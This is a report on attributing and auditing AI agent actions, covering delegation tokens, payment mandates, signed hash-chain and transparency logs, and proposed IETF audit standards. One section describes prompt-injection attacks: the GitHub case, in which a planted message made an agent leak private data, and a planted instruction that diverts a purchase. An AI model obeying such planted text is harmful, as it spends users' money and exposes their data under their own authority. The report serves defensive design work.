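In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller record made up of three tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and describes its capabilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do for this user. A service that receives all three can check who the user is, which agent is calling and whether the delegation allows the request.

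People usually give agents instructions in ordinary language, which a server cannot enforce. South and colleagues propose translating these instructions into precise rules that someone can inspect. "Book me a cheap flight" might become "economy class, at most $600". The translation could be wrong, since the user may have been willing to pay $700 for a direct flight, or may have cared more about a refund than the price. But she can correct a written rule before the agent spends any money, and a court can compare the rule with the ticket afterwards.

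Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases. It uses signed statements called *mandates*. In the launch version, there were two ways to buy:

- If the user is present, the merchant signs the final offer, with the items and the price, and the user signs it too. Her signature covers a hash of the offer.
- If the user is away, she signs an *intent mandate* beforehand. It describes what she wants and can set conditions, such as which merchants the agent may use, whether the purchase must be refundable and when the mandate expires. The agent may then buy something that fits, although the merchant can still insist that she confirm.

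A separate payment mandate tells the bank or card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

Suppose the agent is about to buy a non-refundable business-class ticket for $2,900. The user's protection depends on what she signed.

| What the user signed | Does the ticket fit? |
|---|---|
| Up to $3,000 for a flight | Yes |
| Up to $3,000 for a refundable flight | No |
| Up to $600 for a flight | No |
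| The final offer, after reading it | Yes |
| The final offer, without reading it | Yes |

The first mandate would make the mistake harder to dispute, because the agency could produce the user's signature on a limit of $3,000. Mandates also cover only the purchase they describe. If the user bought her ticket from the agency, her mandate shows what she agreed to buy, but not what the agency ordered from the airline, unless the agency passes the mandate on.

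### What NIST wants from records

A signature on an offer that the user never read is weak evidence of what she wanted. NIST warned in August 2026 that if agents ask for approval too often, people start clicking "allow" without thinking, and the recorded approvals no longer support accountability. Attackers already exploit the same habit by sending people login requests until they accept one.

In its August post, NIST asked organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the user or system operating it. A log entry could then identify both the agent and the person behind it. NIST considers this especially important for payments and health data, where neither side should be able to deny a transaction later. NIST also promised principles for more durable designs, and on 27 October it published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management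 Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Both posts follow the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, which asked how agents could keep tamper-resistant logs of their actions and intentions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Two industry coalitions asked for records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did, as Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. In the flight example, such a record would include both the person's request for a cheap fare and the agent's order for business class.

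NIST's planned demonstration will not test a case like that. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it will focus on agents inside a single enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they use. NIST acknowledges that consumer services are harder, because a company has little control over the agents its customers bring. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

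### Where chains break

A delegation chain is only useful if every service along the way can read it and pass it on. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who is building a product for delegating credentials, raised this problem on an IETF mailing list in May. He described a shopper whose agent buys from many online stores. Some of these stores do not use OAuth and recognise a customer only by a session cookie, a value the site saves in the browser after login. An agent that holds the cookie looks like the customer, and the store has no way to receive a delegation token.

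A shared API key causes a similar break between companies. If the agency's agent places all its orders with the agency's single key, the airline's records start with the agency. The agency may have a perfect record of the chain up to that point, but nothing connects that record to a particular order at the airline. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities.

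Sweeney suggested a signed receipt that covers the action itself and works with any login method the store uses. For example, the agency's agent could include a hash of the user's request in a receipt attached to the airline order. He was responding to Kühlewind and Birkholz, who had proposed a new IETF working group on auditing agents. The IETF held an exploratory session on the idea at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco.

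A chain can also become untraceable inside one operator's system. Suppose the assistant company's agent starts five sub-agents to compare fares and gives each a copy of its own token. If one of them buys a ticket, the airline sees only the parent agent. The sub-agent should not have been able to buy anything, because its job was to search. The parent could instead exchange its token for five new ones, each of which identifies one sub-agent and permits only searching. A sub-agent that tried to book would then fail, and the airline's log would show which one had tried.

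Even a complete chain may name only the product, as `https://agency.example/booking-agent` does, and not the running copy that misread the order. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that engineers at the San Francisco meeting discussed how OAuth has often blurred the distinction between software and a running instance of it. Workload identity can separate the copies, but only if the operator gives each one its own name.

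Flanagan warns against solving these problems by sending everyone more information. An airline can verify that an agent has permission to buy a ticket without learning who granted that permission. A delegation chain that also carried the user's purpose might reveal that she was travelling to a job interview her employer did not know about.

### Valid signatures on an unwanted act

Prompt injection can make an agent do something its user never wanted without breaking the chain of delegation. The attack works because an agent reads instructions and information as the same kind of text. If the agent obeys a command planted in that information, it uses its own genuine credentials, so every signature is valid and the chain correctly leads back to the user.

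Invariant Labs, a security company, demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The researchers posted a malicious message in a public project. When the project's owner asked an agent to look through the messages, the agent followed the planted instructions and copied information from the owner's private projects. Because it was using the owner's access token, it published the information through the owner's account. A delegation token would have shown that an agent was involved, but it would still have named the owner as the person who authorised the agent.

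Narrow permissions can limit the damage. An agent with access to only the public project would have had no private information to leak, and a $600 mandate would stop an agent from following a planted instruction to buy a $2,900 ticket. Narrow permissions help less against an attack that stays within the limits. Suppose the best fare is $400, and a planted sentence causes the agent to buy the same seat from the attacker's website for $590. The user loses $190, but the purchase fits her mandate and the payment looks authorised to her bank.

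In that case, the delegation chain would point investigators towards the user and away from the attacker, who appears only as an ordinary merchant. It would also not show whether the operator had taken reasonable precautions against planted text. A user who regretted a purchase could make the same complaint, and her records would look the same as a real victim's. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the pages the agent read before it paid, which a delegation token does not contain.

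## What can a signed action log prove?

A delegation token records whose authority an agent used. To find out what the agent then did, an investigator needs its action log, a time-ordered record of the pages it read, the messages it sent and the tools it used. Since the late 1970s, cryptographers have worked on ways to detect changes to such records. Their methods work well for detecting edits to old entries if an outsider already holds a fingerprint of the log, but they do little to detect an entry that was false from the start.

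### Chaining the entries

An operator can begin by signing each log entry. An intruder without the secret key then can't change ECONOMY to BUSINESS without invalidating the entry's signature, but can still delete the entry undetected, because each signature covers only its own entry.

A hash chain ties the entries together. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposed it to prevent a bribed time-stamping service from backdating documents. Each new time stamp includes a hash of the previous one, so a backdated document would not fit anywhere in the sequence.

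Suppose the booking agency's log has four entries: a search, the order it received, a payment and a receipt. The software uses the toy hash from the flight example, but adds the previous entry's hash to the letter total before dividing by 33. The last column shows the hashes if someone changes the second entry to BUSINESS, which has a letter total of 108.

| Entry | Letter total | Original hash | Hash after the change |
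|---|---|---|---|
| SEARCH | 54 | 54 mod 33 = 21 | 21 |
| ECONOMY | 90 | (21 + 90) mod 33 = 12 | (21 + 108) mod 33 = 30 |
| PAYMENT | 94 | (12 + 94) mod 33 = 7 | (30 + 94) mod 33 = 25 |
| RECEIPT | 76 | (7 + 76) mod 33 = 17 | (25 + 76) mod 33 = 2 |

If an employee changes the order but leaves the hashes alone, anyone who checks the second entry gets 30 instead of 12. Replacing the 12 with 30 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later hash, and the last one becomes 2. Anyone who saved the original last hash, 17, will notice the difference, so one saved hash can expose a change to any of the four entries.

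If nobody outside the agency saved it, the signatures don't help. Suppose the agency signs the last hash using the miniature RSA keys from earlier, with 7 as its secret key. It can sign either version:

17⁷ mod 33 = 8 and 2⁷ mod 33 = 29.

Both signatures are valid, since 8³ mod 33 = 17 and 29³ mod 33 = 2. A court that sees only the second version finds an unbroken chain with a valid signature. But if the user kept the value 17 and its signature, 8, she can prove that the agency once signed a different history.

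Hood (2026) proposes such a chain for agents in *AGTP Identifier Chain*. Each signed record carries the hash of the agent's previous record, and a record with no known predecessor counts as evidence of forgery or omission. That rule could also flag an honest operator whose server crashed and lost a record, and it would miss an operator that rewrote its entire chain, because the new chain would have no break. The wider proposal includes a public log, but only for events such as creating an agent or revoking its identity. Hashes of individual actions are not logged there, but they are sent with the agent's responses, so a customer who saves one can later expose any change to that agent's earlier records.

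### One entry among a million

The proof that an early entry belongs to a chain gets longer as the chain grows. To show that the second entry leads to the last hash, the agency has to supply a hash for every entry in between. If the log has 1,048,576 entries, that is more than a million hashes, or about 34 megabytes.

Ralph Merkle found a much shorter proof in 1979. In a Merkle tree, the software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash remains. This last hash, called the *root*, changes if any entry changes.

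If there are four entries, the agency can prove that ECONOMY is the second by supplying the hash of the first entry and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The user hashes ECONOMY herself and combines the result with the first entry's hash. She then combines that with the combined hash of the third and fourth, and checks whether the result matches the root she already holds.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. Since

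2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

the agency can prove one entry among 1,048,576 with 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes.

The agency also doesn't have to show anyone the other entries. But short entries are easy to guess. Someone who knows that an entry must be either ECONOMY or BUSINESS can hash both words and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it.

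### Two histories from one keeper

A root protects two parties only if they both hold the same root, because the agency could keep two trees and give the airline the root of one and a court the root of the other.

A *transparency log* makes it harder to change past entries undetected. Its keeper must be able to prove that an entry is in the log and that each new version contains every earlier entry in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Crosby and Wallach (2009) devised short proofs of both kinds in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*.

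The best-known transparency logs hold website certificates, the files that let a browser tell a real site from an impostor. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, created false ones for Google and other sites. Google engineers Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the specification for *Certificate Transparency* in 2013. Certificates now go into public logs, so a company can search for certificates issued in its name that it never ordered.

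Outside witnesses check that the keeper shows everyone the same log. Each witness stores the last root it saw. When the keeper presents a new root, the witness requests proof that the new tree extends the old one, and signs the root only if the proof is valid. Syta and colleagues (2016) developed a way for large groups of witnesses to do this in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*.

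Suppose there are five witnesses, and people accept a root only if three have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the keeper needs six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both. If two signatures were enough, the keeper could show one history to two honest witnesses and another to two others. If four were required, at least three witnesses would have to sign both roots, but the log would stall whenever two were offline.

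A witness can also be very simple. From 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, published a hash every week in the notices section of the *New York Times*. To change the record unnoticed, someone would have had to replace every copy of the newspaper.

### Can a signed log rule out denial?

Some designers of agent systems claim much more for signed logs. In *InterSAGE*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) list an agent denying a high-impact action, such as a money transfer, among the main threats. They attribute this threat to unsigned records and editable logs. Their design records every action in a hash chain, signed with a key protected by the operating system's kernel. They say that, without a trusted third party, this achieves *non-repudiation*, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny what it did.

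The mathematics does not support so strong a claim. A signed hash chain on the operator's own computer leaves at least four problems:

- The agent may act without making an entry. Deleting an entry breaks the chain, but an action that never had an entry leaves no gap.
- The entry may be false when the software writes it, as Horizon's shortfalls were, and the chain then preserves the error.
- A thief may have the secret key. This also helps a dishonest operator, which can disown an order it regrets by blaming a thief.
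- The only holder of the chain may rewrite it before anyone else has seen any of it.

InterSAGE's key protection could stop a hijacked agent from copying the key and forging records of its past actions. It protects less against the operator, who often administers the computer and its kernel.

Zou and colleagues had earlier built a system that stored records on a blockchain. They moved away from it because of delays, transaction fees and the need for every participant to share a ledger. However, the shared ledger also gave outsiders a copy of the history. *InterSAGE* describes accountability only in outline and leaves proofs and performance tests to later papers.

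Kühlewind and Birkholz take the opposite view in their audit architecture. They accept that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful, but argue that it "cannot, by itself, deliver non-repudiation to a third party", and the four problems above support their argument.

### Three remedies and their costs

An operator can send its log, or only the root of its Merkle tree, to a separate keeper. Sending roots costs almost nothing, because one 32-byte root a minute adds up to 46 kilobytes a day, however many actions the log covers. The larger expense is paying an independent company to stay online for years and getting witnesses to check it. The keeper also sees only what the operator sends, so if the operator sends a false entry, the keeper will preserve it.

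Another option is for both sides to sign a record of each exchange. If the agency has signed a receipt for an economy order, any log it later produces showing a business-class order will contradict that receipt. Signing takes a computer well under a millisecond, so the main difficulty is getting thousands of companies to use the same format. One side also has to sign first, so the agency's agent could accept the user's signed order and never return a receipt. The user's agent can refuse to pay until the receipt arrives, but that doesn't help if the order alone did the damage. And if one company controls both agents, it can sign anything for both of them.

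*Hardware attestation* uses a chip that measures the software running on a computer, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with a protected key. An outsider can compare this measurement with the one expected from a program that records actions accurately. The operator needs suitable hardware, and outsiders need a new expected measurement after every software update. An attestation, like a workload identity certificate, stays valid even if the agent follows a planted instruction.

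The operator may also be able to attack the chip, since the computer is often in its own building. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can produce attestations for software that is not running.

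| Problem | Separate log keeper | Signatures from both sides | Hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without making an entry | No help | The other side's copy reveals the action | Helps if every action must pass through the attested recorder |
| The entry is false when written | No help | The other side can refuse to sign it | Helps if someone has tampered with the recorder |
| A thief has the key | Prevents backdated entries | Little help, since the other side may sign in good faith | Makes the key harder to copy |
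| The only holder rewrites the chain | Exposes changes to anything already registered | Exposes changes to shared records | Little help if the operator can restore an old copy of the disk |

If someone other than the operator keeps the log, the operator's claim that a thief used its key to sign an order also becomes easier to challenge. If the log shows that the operator registered the order in March and reported the theft in June, two weeks after the user complained, a court may doubt the claim.

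### The IETF audit architecture

Kühlewind and Birkholz combine these remedies in the September 2026 version of their proposal. Each participant keeps records of its own behaviour, and a separate auditing service puts them into a standard form, signs them and registers the important ones in a transparency log. Attestation can show what software produced a record, and registration shows that the record existed with that content when it was logged. Organisations may use either, both or neither, depending on how strong they need the evidence to be.

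There are four types of record. Interaction records cover requests, replies and approvals, including conversations between agents. Action records cover what an agent did to another system, and delegation records cover the authority it passed on. Authorization transition records cover each change in what an agent may do, such as a new approval or a withdrawn permission. An auditor can put these changes in order to work out what an agent was allowed to do at any moment.

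A shared *audit context* connects the records. Each request carries it in its headers or inside an access token. The context contains an identifier for the whole job (the trace ID), one for the immediately preceding event (the parent ID), and details of who is acting and for whom. In the flight example, the records all have the same trace ID and might look like this.

| Record | Parent | Type | Content |
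|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Interaction | The user asks for a cheap flight |
| 2 | 1 | Authorization transition | The user approves economy class, up to $600 |
| 3 | 2 | Delegation | The assistant company's agent passes this authority to the agency's agent |
| 4 | 3 | Action | The agency's agent orders business class from the airline |

To trace the wrong ticket, an auditor can follow the parent IDs back from record 4. Record 3 permitted only economy class, so the agency's agent was the first to depart from the user's wishes. Without the shared identifiers, the auditor might have four accurate records in three companies' databases and no way to tell that they concern the same trip.

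The auditor doesn't have to rely on the agency for record 4 because, under the proposal, the airline makes its own record of the request as it arrived rather than copying the agent's description of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted and the store of records as only partly trusted. For the strongest protection, they suggest registering records in several transparency logs and checking that the logs agree.

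The paper also allows each agent's operator to run its own store and send its records to the other side over their existing connection, which is cheaper but requires more trust in the operators. It acknowledges three cases that the architecture does not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, participants who all collude, and a model whose goals are the problem.

The proposal is still a sketch with placeholder field names, and it leaves the record formats, headers and registration rules to future work. Its records are meant for investigations after the event, so it would not have stopped the agency's agent from buying the wrong ticket.

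### A working group on its second attempt

Kühlewind announced the idea to other IETF participants on 19 May 2026, in an email headed *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026). Three days later, Kühlewind formally requested a session of up to two hours to set up a working group, expecting about 100 people (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The supporters, who included Pam Dingle of Microsoft, argued that existing standards each capture part of what happens but offer no common way to connect a user's wishes, the delegation chain and the resulting actions across companies.

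The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind's filing. The exploratory session followed in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda allotted half an hour to the scope and charter and excluded presentations of proposed solutions. Speakers described uses for consumers, for companies setting up cloud services, and for auditing audio and text. Flanagan wrote about the meeting on 1 December and reported no decision on whether to form the group.

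### Who can make everyone keep records?

An agent can keep an InterSAGE chain without any help from the companies it deals with. The audit architecture requires all of those companies to take part, but it produces stronger evidence, because a forger would have to make several companies' records agree.

Whether anyone can make agents take part in logging depends on the setting. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can order all of them to send records to a system that the teams running the agents cannot edit.

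In the second setting, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules. A travel marketplace, for example, could admit only agencies and airlines that sign receipts in a common format. It could also suspend an agency whose records repeatedly conflicted with everyone else's.

On the open internet, the third setting, no central authority governs the agents. The user in the flight example is in this setting, where she most needs other companies' records but has the least power to demand them. Her agent can ask an unfamiliar agency for a signed receipt, but if the agency refuses, the agent can only go elsewhere or accept the risk. Reid and colleagues warn that the available controls move further out of an organisation's reach with each step from the first setting to the third. Records become harder to obtain in the same way.

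### Finding the fault in a complete log

An investigator may struggle to tell which agent caused a failure even when every record is complete and accurate. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent responsible. Their Who&When benchmark contains logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

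The models used one of three methods: reading the entire log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contained the mistake. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but found the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Reading the whole log at once worked better for naming the agent, while going step by step worked better for finding the mistake.

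*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West et al., 2025) improved on this by having a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a corrected step, and predict whether the correction would have made the task succeed. On logs from automatically generated systems, the method found the decisive step 47.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the baseline. On the harder logs from hand-built systems, accuracy rose from 12.1% to 29.3%.

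Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the much stronger models of late 2026 probably do better. But even a tool that identified the right agent 90% of the time would get one of every ten disputes wrong. It could help an investigator choose where to look first, but it wouldn't be accurate enough to decide who should pay. Real disputes are also likely to be harder than the benchmark, because the logs belong to different companies, some entries are missing, and someone may have falsified others.

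The benchmark's definition of a decisive step can also differ from what people mean by fault. Suppose the user's agent turns "a cheap flight" into "a good flight", and the agency's agent then orders business class without asking about the budget. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong ticket. Under the benchmark's definition, the decisive step would be the user's agent's mistake because it came first, but a court might decide that a travel agency should have checked before spending $2,900 of a customer's money.

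## Where do intermediaries break the link to the source?

Even a complete log helps little if the company that kept it cannot tell who sent each request. In the flight example, a request may pass through systems that neither the user nor the airline chose, such as an employer's security gateway, a server that provides tools to agents, or a network that speeds up websites. Most of these systems alter or replace requests for ordinary technical reasons. The link to the source can break in three ways.

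| What happens | What the airline sees | Who may still hold the missing link |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary changes something the sender signed | A signature that fails | The intermediary, if it kept the original |
| An intermediary ends the connection and sends a new request under its own name | The intermediary | The intermediary, if it logged where the request came from |
| The agent works inside a person's logged-in session and attaches no identifier | The customer | The company that runs the agent |

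Email and telephone companies have struggled with altered and replaced messages for years.

### A footer on a signed email

Many mail servers sign outgoing messages using a standard called DKIM. The signature covers a hash of the message body and some of the headers, usually including the subject line. The recipient's server looks up the sender's public key under the sender's domain name and checks the signature.

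A mailing list typically adds its name to the subject line and a footer about unsubscribing. Suppose someone sends the message ECONOMY to a list, which adds the word FOOTER. The sender signed the toy hash of the original message, 24, but the longer text adds up to 169, which leaves a remainder of 4. The signature fails, and the recipient's server cannot distinguish the harmless footer from a forger's edit.

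Another check, SPF, compares the sending server's address with a list that the domain's owner publishes. It fails even if a forwarder changes nothing, because the message now comes from the forwarder's server.

These failures did little harm until mail companies began to act on them. In April 2014 Yahoo asked other companies to reject any message with a Yahoo address in the "From" line unless it passed one of the two checks for Yahoo's domain. Messages that Yahoo users sent to mailing lists began to bounce. Some list software then unsubscribed the people whose mail servers had rejected the messages.

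Engineers tried several repairs:

- The sender can sign only the first part of the body, so that a list can add a footer. But then anyone else can add text too.
- The list can put its own address in the "From" line and sign the message itself. The check passes, but it now identifies the list instead of the author.
- Under a 2019 experiment called ARC, the list records that the original signature was valid on arrival, and signs that record. The recipient has to trust the list, because a dishonest one could vouch for a signature that never existed.

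IETF engineers are working on a successor, DKIM2, in which an intermediary records how to undo its changes. The recipient could then remove FOOTER, get 24 again, and check the author's signature without trusting the list. This doesn't work if the intermediary has removed something it will not pass on, such as a dangerous attachment.

### Phone calls that arrive unsigned

Fraudsters often fake the number that appears on a phone's screen. To counter this, US regulators required large phone companies to adopt a pair of standards called STIR/SHAKEN by mid-2021. Under these standards, the company where a call starts signs the calling number, the number called and the time, and uses one of three attestation levels to state how much it knows about the caller.

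TransNexus, which sells software for signing and checking calls, collects monthly figures from hundreds of phone companies. According to its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), 54.8% of the calls those companies received that month arrived signed, the highest share TransNexus has recorded.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls at this level |
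|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who has the right to use this number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to only 47.5% of calls, and TransNexus does not explain the difference. Robocalls are rarer at level A, but the company that signs a call also chooses the call's level. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71% of signed calls had level A.

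A signature can also disappear on the way. It travels in a field of the message that sets up an internet call. Older parts of the phone network use a signalling format with no room for it, so the equipment at the boundary passes on the number and drops the signature. If the call later returns to an internet-based network, a company there can sign it, but usually knows only who handed it the call, so the new signature leads to that company rather than to the caller.

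Signing more phone calls at the start does not always mean that more arrive signed. In March 2026 the number of companies authorised to sign calls was rising, but the share of calls that arrived signed fell to 42.7%. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to calls crossing older segments of the phone network. One workaround is to send the signature separately over the internet, so that the receiving company can match it to the call. This requires the companies at both ends to take part, but not the ones in between.

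### Gateways and tool servers

Many websites use a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of pages close to visitors and forwards other requests to the website's own server. An agent's encrypted connection ends at the CDN, which opens a second connection to the server. If the agent proved its identity only when opening the first connection, that proof does not reach the server.

Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing web requests, puts the signature inside the request so that it can survive forwarding. The signature can still fail if a CDN changes a signed part of the request. For example, the signature may cover the name airline.example, while the CDN forwards the request to an internal address such as server7.airline.example. Meunier and Major suggest signing each search term in an address individually, so that the signature stays valid when a CDN reorders the terms.

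The CDN can avoid these problems by checking the signature before it changes anything and telling the airline the result. The airline then depends on the CDN's report, much as an email recipient depends on a mailing list's under ARC. The airline must also block requests that bypass the CDN, because otherwise anyone could send it a false report.

Meunier and Major also allow an intermediary to add its own signature. If the intermediary has not changed the signed parts, its signature can cover the agent's, which shows that the agent's signature was already there when the intermediary signed. If it has changed a signed part, it must sign only on its own behalf and leave the agent's signature untouched. The airline would then receive a valid signature from the intermediary and one from the assistant company that fails verification. Even two valid signatures would not show that the assistant company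 had authorised the intermediary to act for it.

Many employers have a gateway that decrypts and inspects their staff's web traffic before sending it on. A company may also send all its agents' requests to a model vendor through one gateway with a single account. If one of 300 agents causes trouble, the vendor can identify only the company. The company can usually restore the link by logging which agent sent each request, because it controls both the agents and the gateway.

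Tool servers are a harder case because they often belong to someone other than the agent's operator. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. If a travel company runs a tool server that books flights through its own airline account, the airline sees that account on every booking, whichever agent requested it.

MCP's rules forbid the tool server from passing the user's access token on to the airline, because a token issued for the tool server should work only there. If airlines accepted tokens meant for other services, a dishonest tool server could use its customers' tokens to act as them elsewhere. The tool server should instead obtain a new token for the airline, ideally one that names both the user and the agent. But many services accept only an ordinary API key. If the airline does too, its records can be traced back only as far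 as the tool server, unless the server's owner kept a log.

### Resold access to models

A reseller buys access to models from a vendor and sells it to its own customers, often combining several vendors' models in one bill. In the earlier example of an agent that overwhelms another company's servers, the vendor might find the right session but learn only the reseller's name, because the session ran under the reseller's account. If the reseller's customer is an app with its own users, the reseller and the app both have to search their records before anyone finds the user.

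OpenAI and Anthropic let business customers attach a code for each end user to their requests. The code can be a hash or a random value, so the vendor doesn't need the user's name. If requests cause trouble, the vendor can tell the reseller which code they carried, and the reseller can look up the customer. But the reseller assigns the codes, so it can leave them out or give one customer a new code every day.

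Attackers could also run their agents on access bought from a reseller that operates without the vendor's permission. The account at the vendor might then belong to someone whose key was stolen, or to someone who was paid to open it. The vendor can close the account, which stops the attack for a while, but the name on it may not help much in finding the attacker. Only the reseller knows who paid for the access, and it has good reason not to keep records.

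Vendors could require legitimate resellers to state how well they know each customer, as phone companies do with attestation levels. The robocall figures suggest that vendors shouldn't rely on these statements alone. Vendors could check the statements against complaints about each reseller's customers, and limit resellers whose "known" customers draw the most complaints.

### A shopping agent in the customer's browser

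When an agent works inside a person's logged-in session, the website may receive nothing that identifies the agent. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over such an agent since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant. If a customer asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The customer's browser makes all the requests to Amazon, using the customer's account. Amazon's records therefore show a customer shopping, even though Perplexity's servers are directing the browser.

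*Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its Comet browser, which it could have done by changing the line of text that names the browser. The change would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" its attempts to identify the agent, and argued that this interfered with Amazon's management of security risks.

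Perplexity argues that an assistant working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. This is a reasonable argument for access, since people may use other software to help them shop, but a weaker one against disclosure. If a customer later disputes an order, Amazon, the customer and the bank would all benefit from knowing whether a person or an agent placed it. But identifying the agent to Amazon would also have made it easy to block, and Amazon had already told Perplexity that the agent was unwelcome.

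Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store. Eight days later, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had paused the order.

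On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The law applies to "whoever" gains access without authorisation. The judges took "whoever" to mean a person, and they considered the assistant a tool. It also mattered to them that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They warned that a broader reading could make customers criminally liable for using an AI browser.

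The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the outcome might differ if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service under contract law. Because the appeal concerned a temporary order, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the hacking claims.

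Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners should be able to set the terms for agents entering their systems, according to MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This time Amazon is relying on contract law.

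The August ruling may encourage AI companies to build agents that are harder to attribute. Ropes & Gray advise these companies that they face less risk under the hacking law if their agents contact other websites from the user's own device. But websites have difficulty recognising such an agent unless it identifies itself. An agent that runs on its developer's servers is easier to recognise but may expose the developer to more legal risk.

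Meta's Muse is an agent of that kind. Amazon began blocking it on 20 September and complained, among other things, that it did not identify itself while browsing. About three weeks later, Meta quietly started signing some of Muse's requests. Meta has not said whether the two are connected. Signing might not persuade Amazon to unblock Muse, because Amazon also objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords.

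Sweeney, the engineer who raised the problem of shops that recognise customers only by a session cookie, thinks the gap between user and operator is wider for consumers' agents than for companies' agents. The Comet case supports this view. An employer can require its staff's agents to identify themselves, but Amazon could not require this of its customers' browsers.

### Five hops at 90%

A small loss at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose a request makes five hops, through an employer's gateway, a tool server, the booking agency, a CDN and the airline's own systems. If each hop independently keeps the identifier 90% of the time, the chance that it survives all five is

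0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. After ten hops it would be 35%. To get 90% of identifiers through five hops, each hop would have to keep about 98% of them.

These figures assume that losses at different hops are independent, but evidence from the phone network suggests they are not. TNS (2026), a company that provides services to phone networks, reports that 85% of the traffic between the largest US phone companies was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% between smaller ones. Smaller companies have been slower to replace old equipment, so a call that passes through several of them may encounter old equipment more than once. Similarly, if three companies on an agent's route use the same gateway software, and it removes headers it does not recognise, the first gateway will remove those headers and the other two will cause no further loss.

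The result can vary widely even if each hop keeps the identifier 90% of the time on average.

| How the losses are distributed | Identifiers left after five hops |
|---|---|
| Each hop drops a different 10% of requests | 50% |
| Losses at each hop are independent | 59% |
| 80% of requests meet only hops that keep 98%, and the rest meet only hops that keep 58% | 74% |
| Every hop drops the same 10% of requests | 90% |

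Clustered losses leave more identifiers intact overall, but they concentrate the failures on certain routes, which people who want to avoid attribution may choose. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests, without proof, that some companies deliberately send calls over older segments to hide that they signed them. The incentive to do so is clear. Even if 74% of all agent requests kept their identifiers, the share could be far lower among those an investigator most needs to trace.

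## Do origin labels stay on what agents produce?

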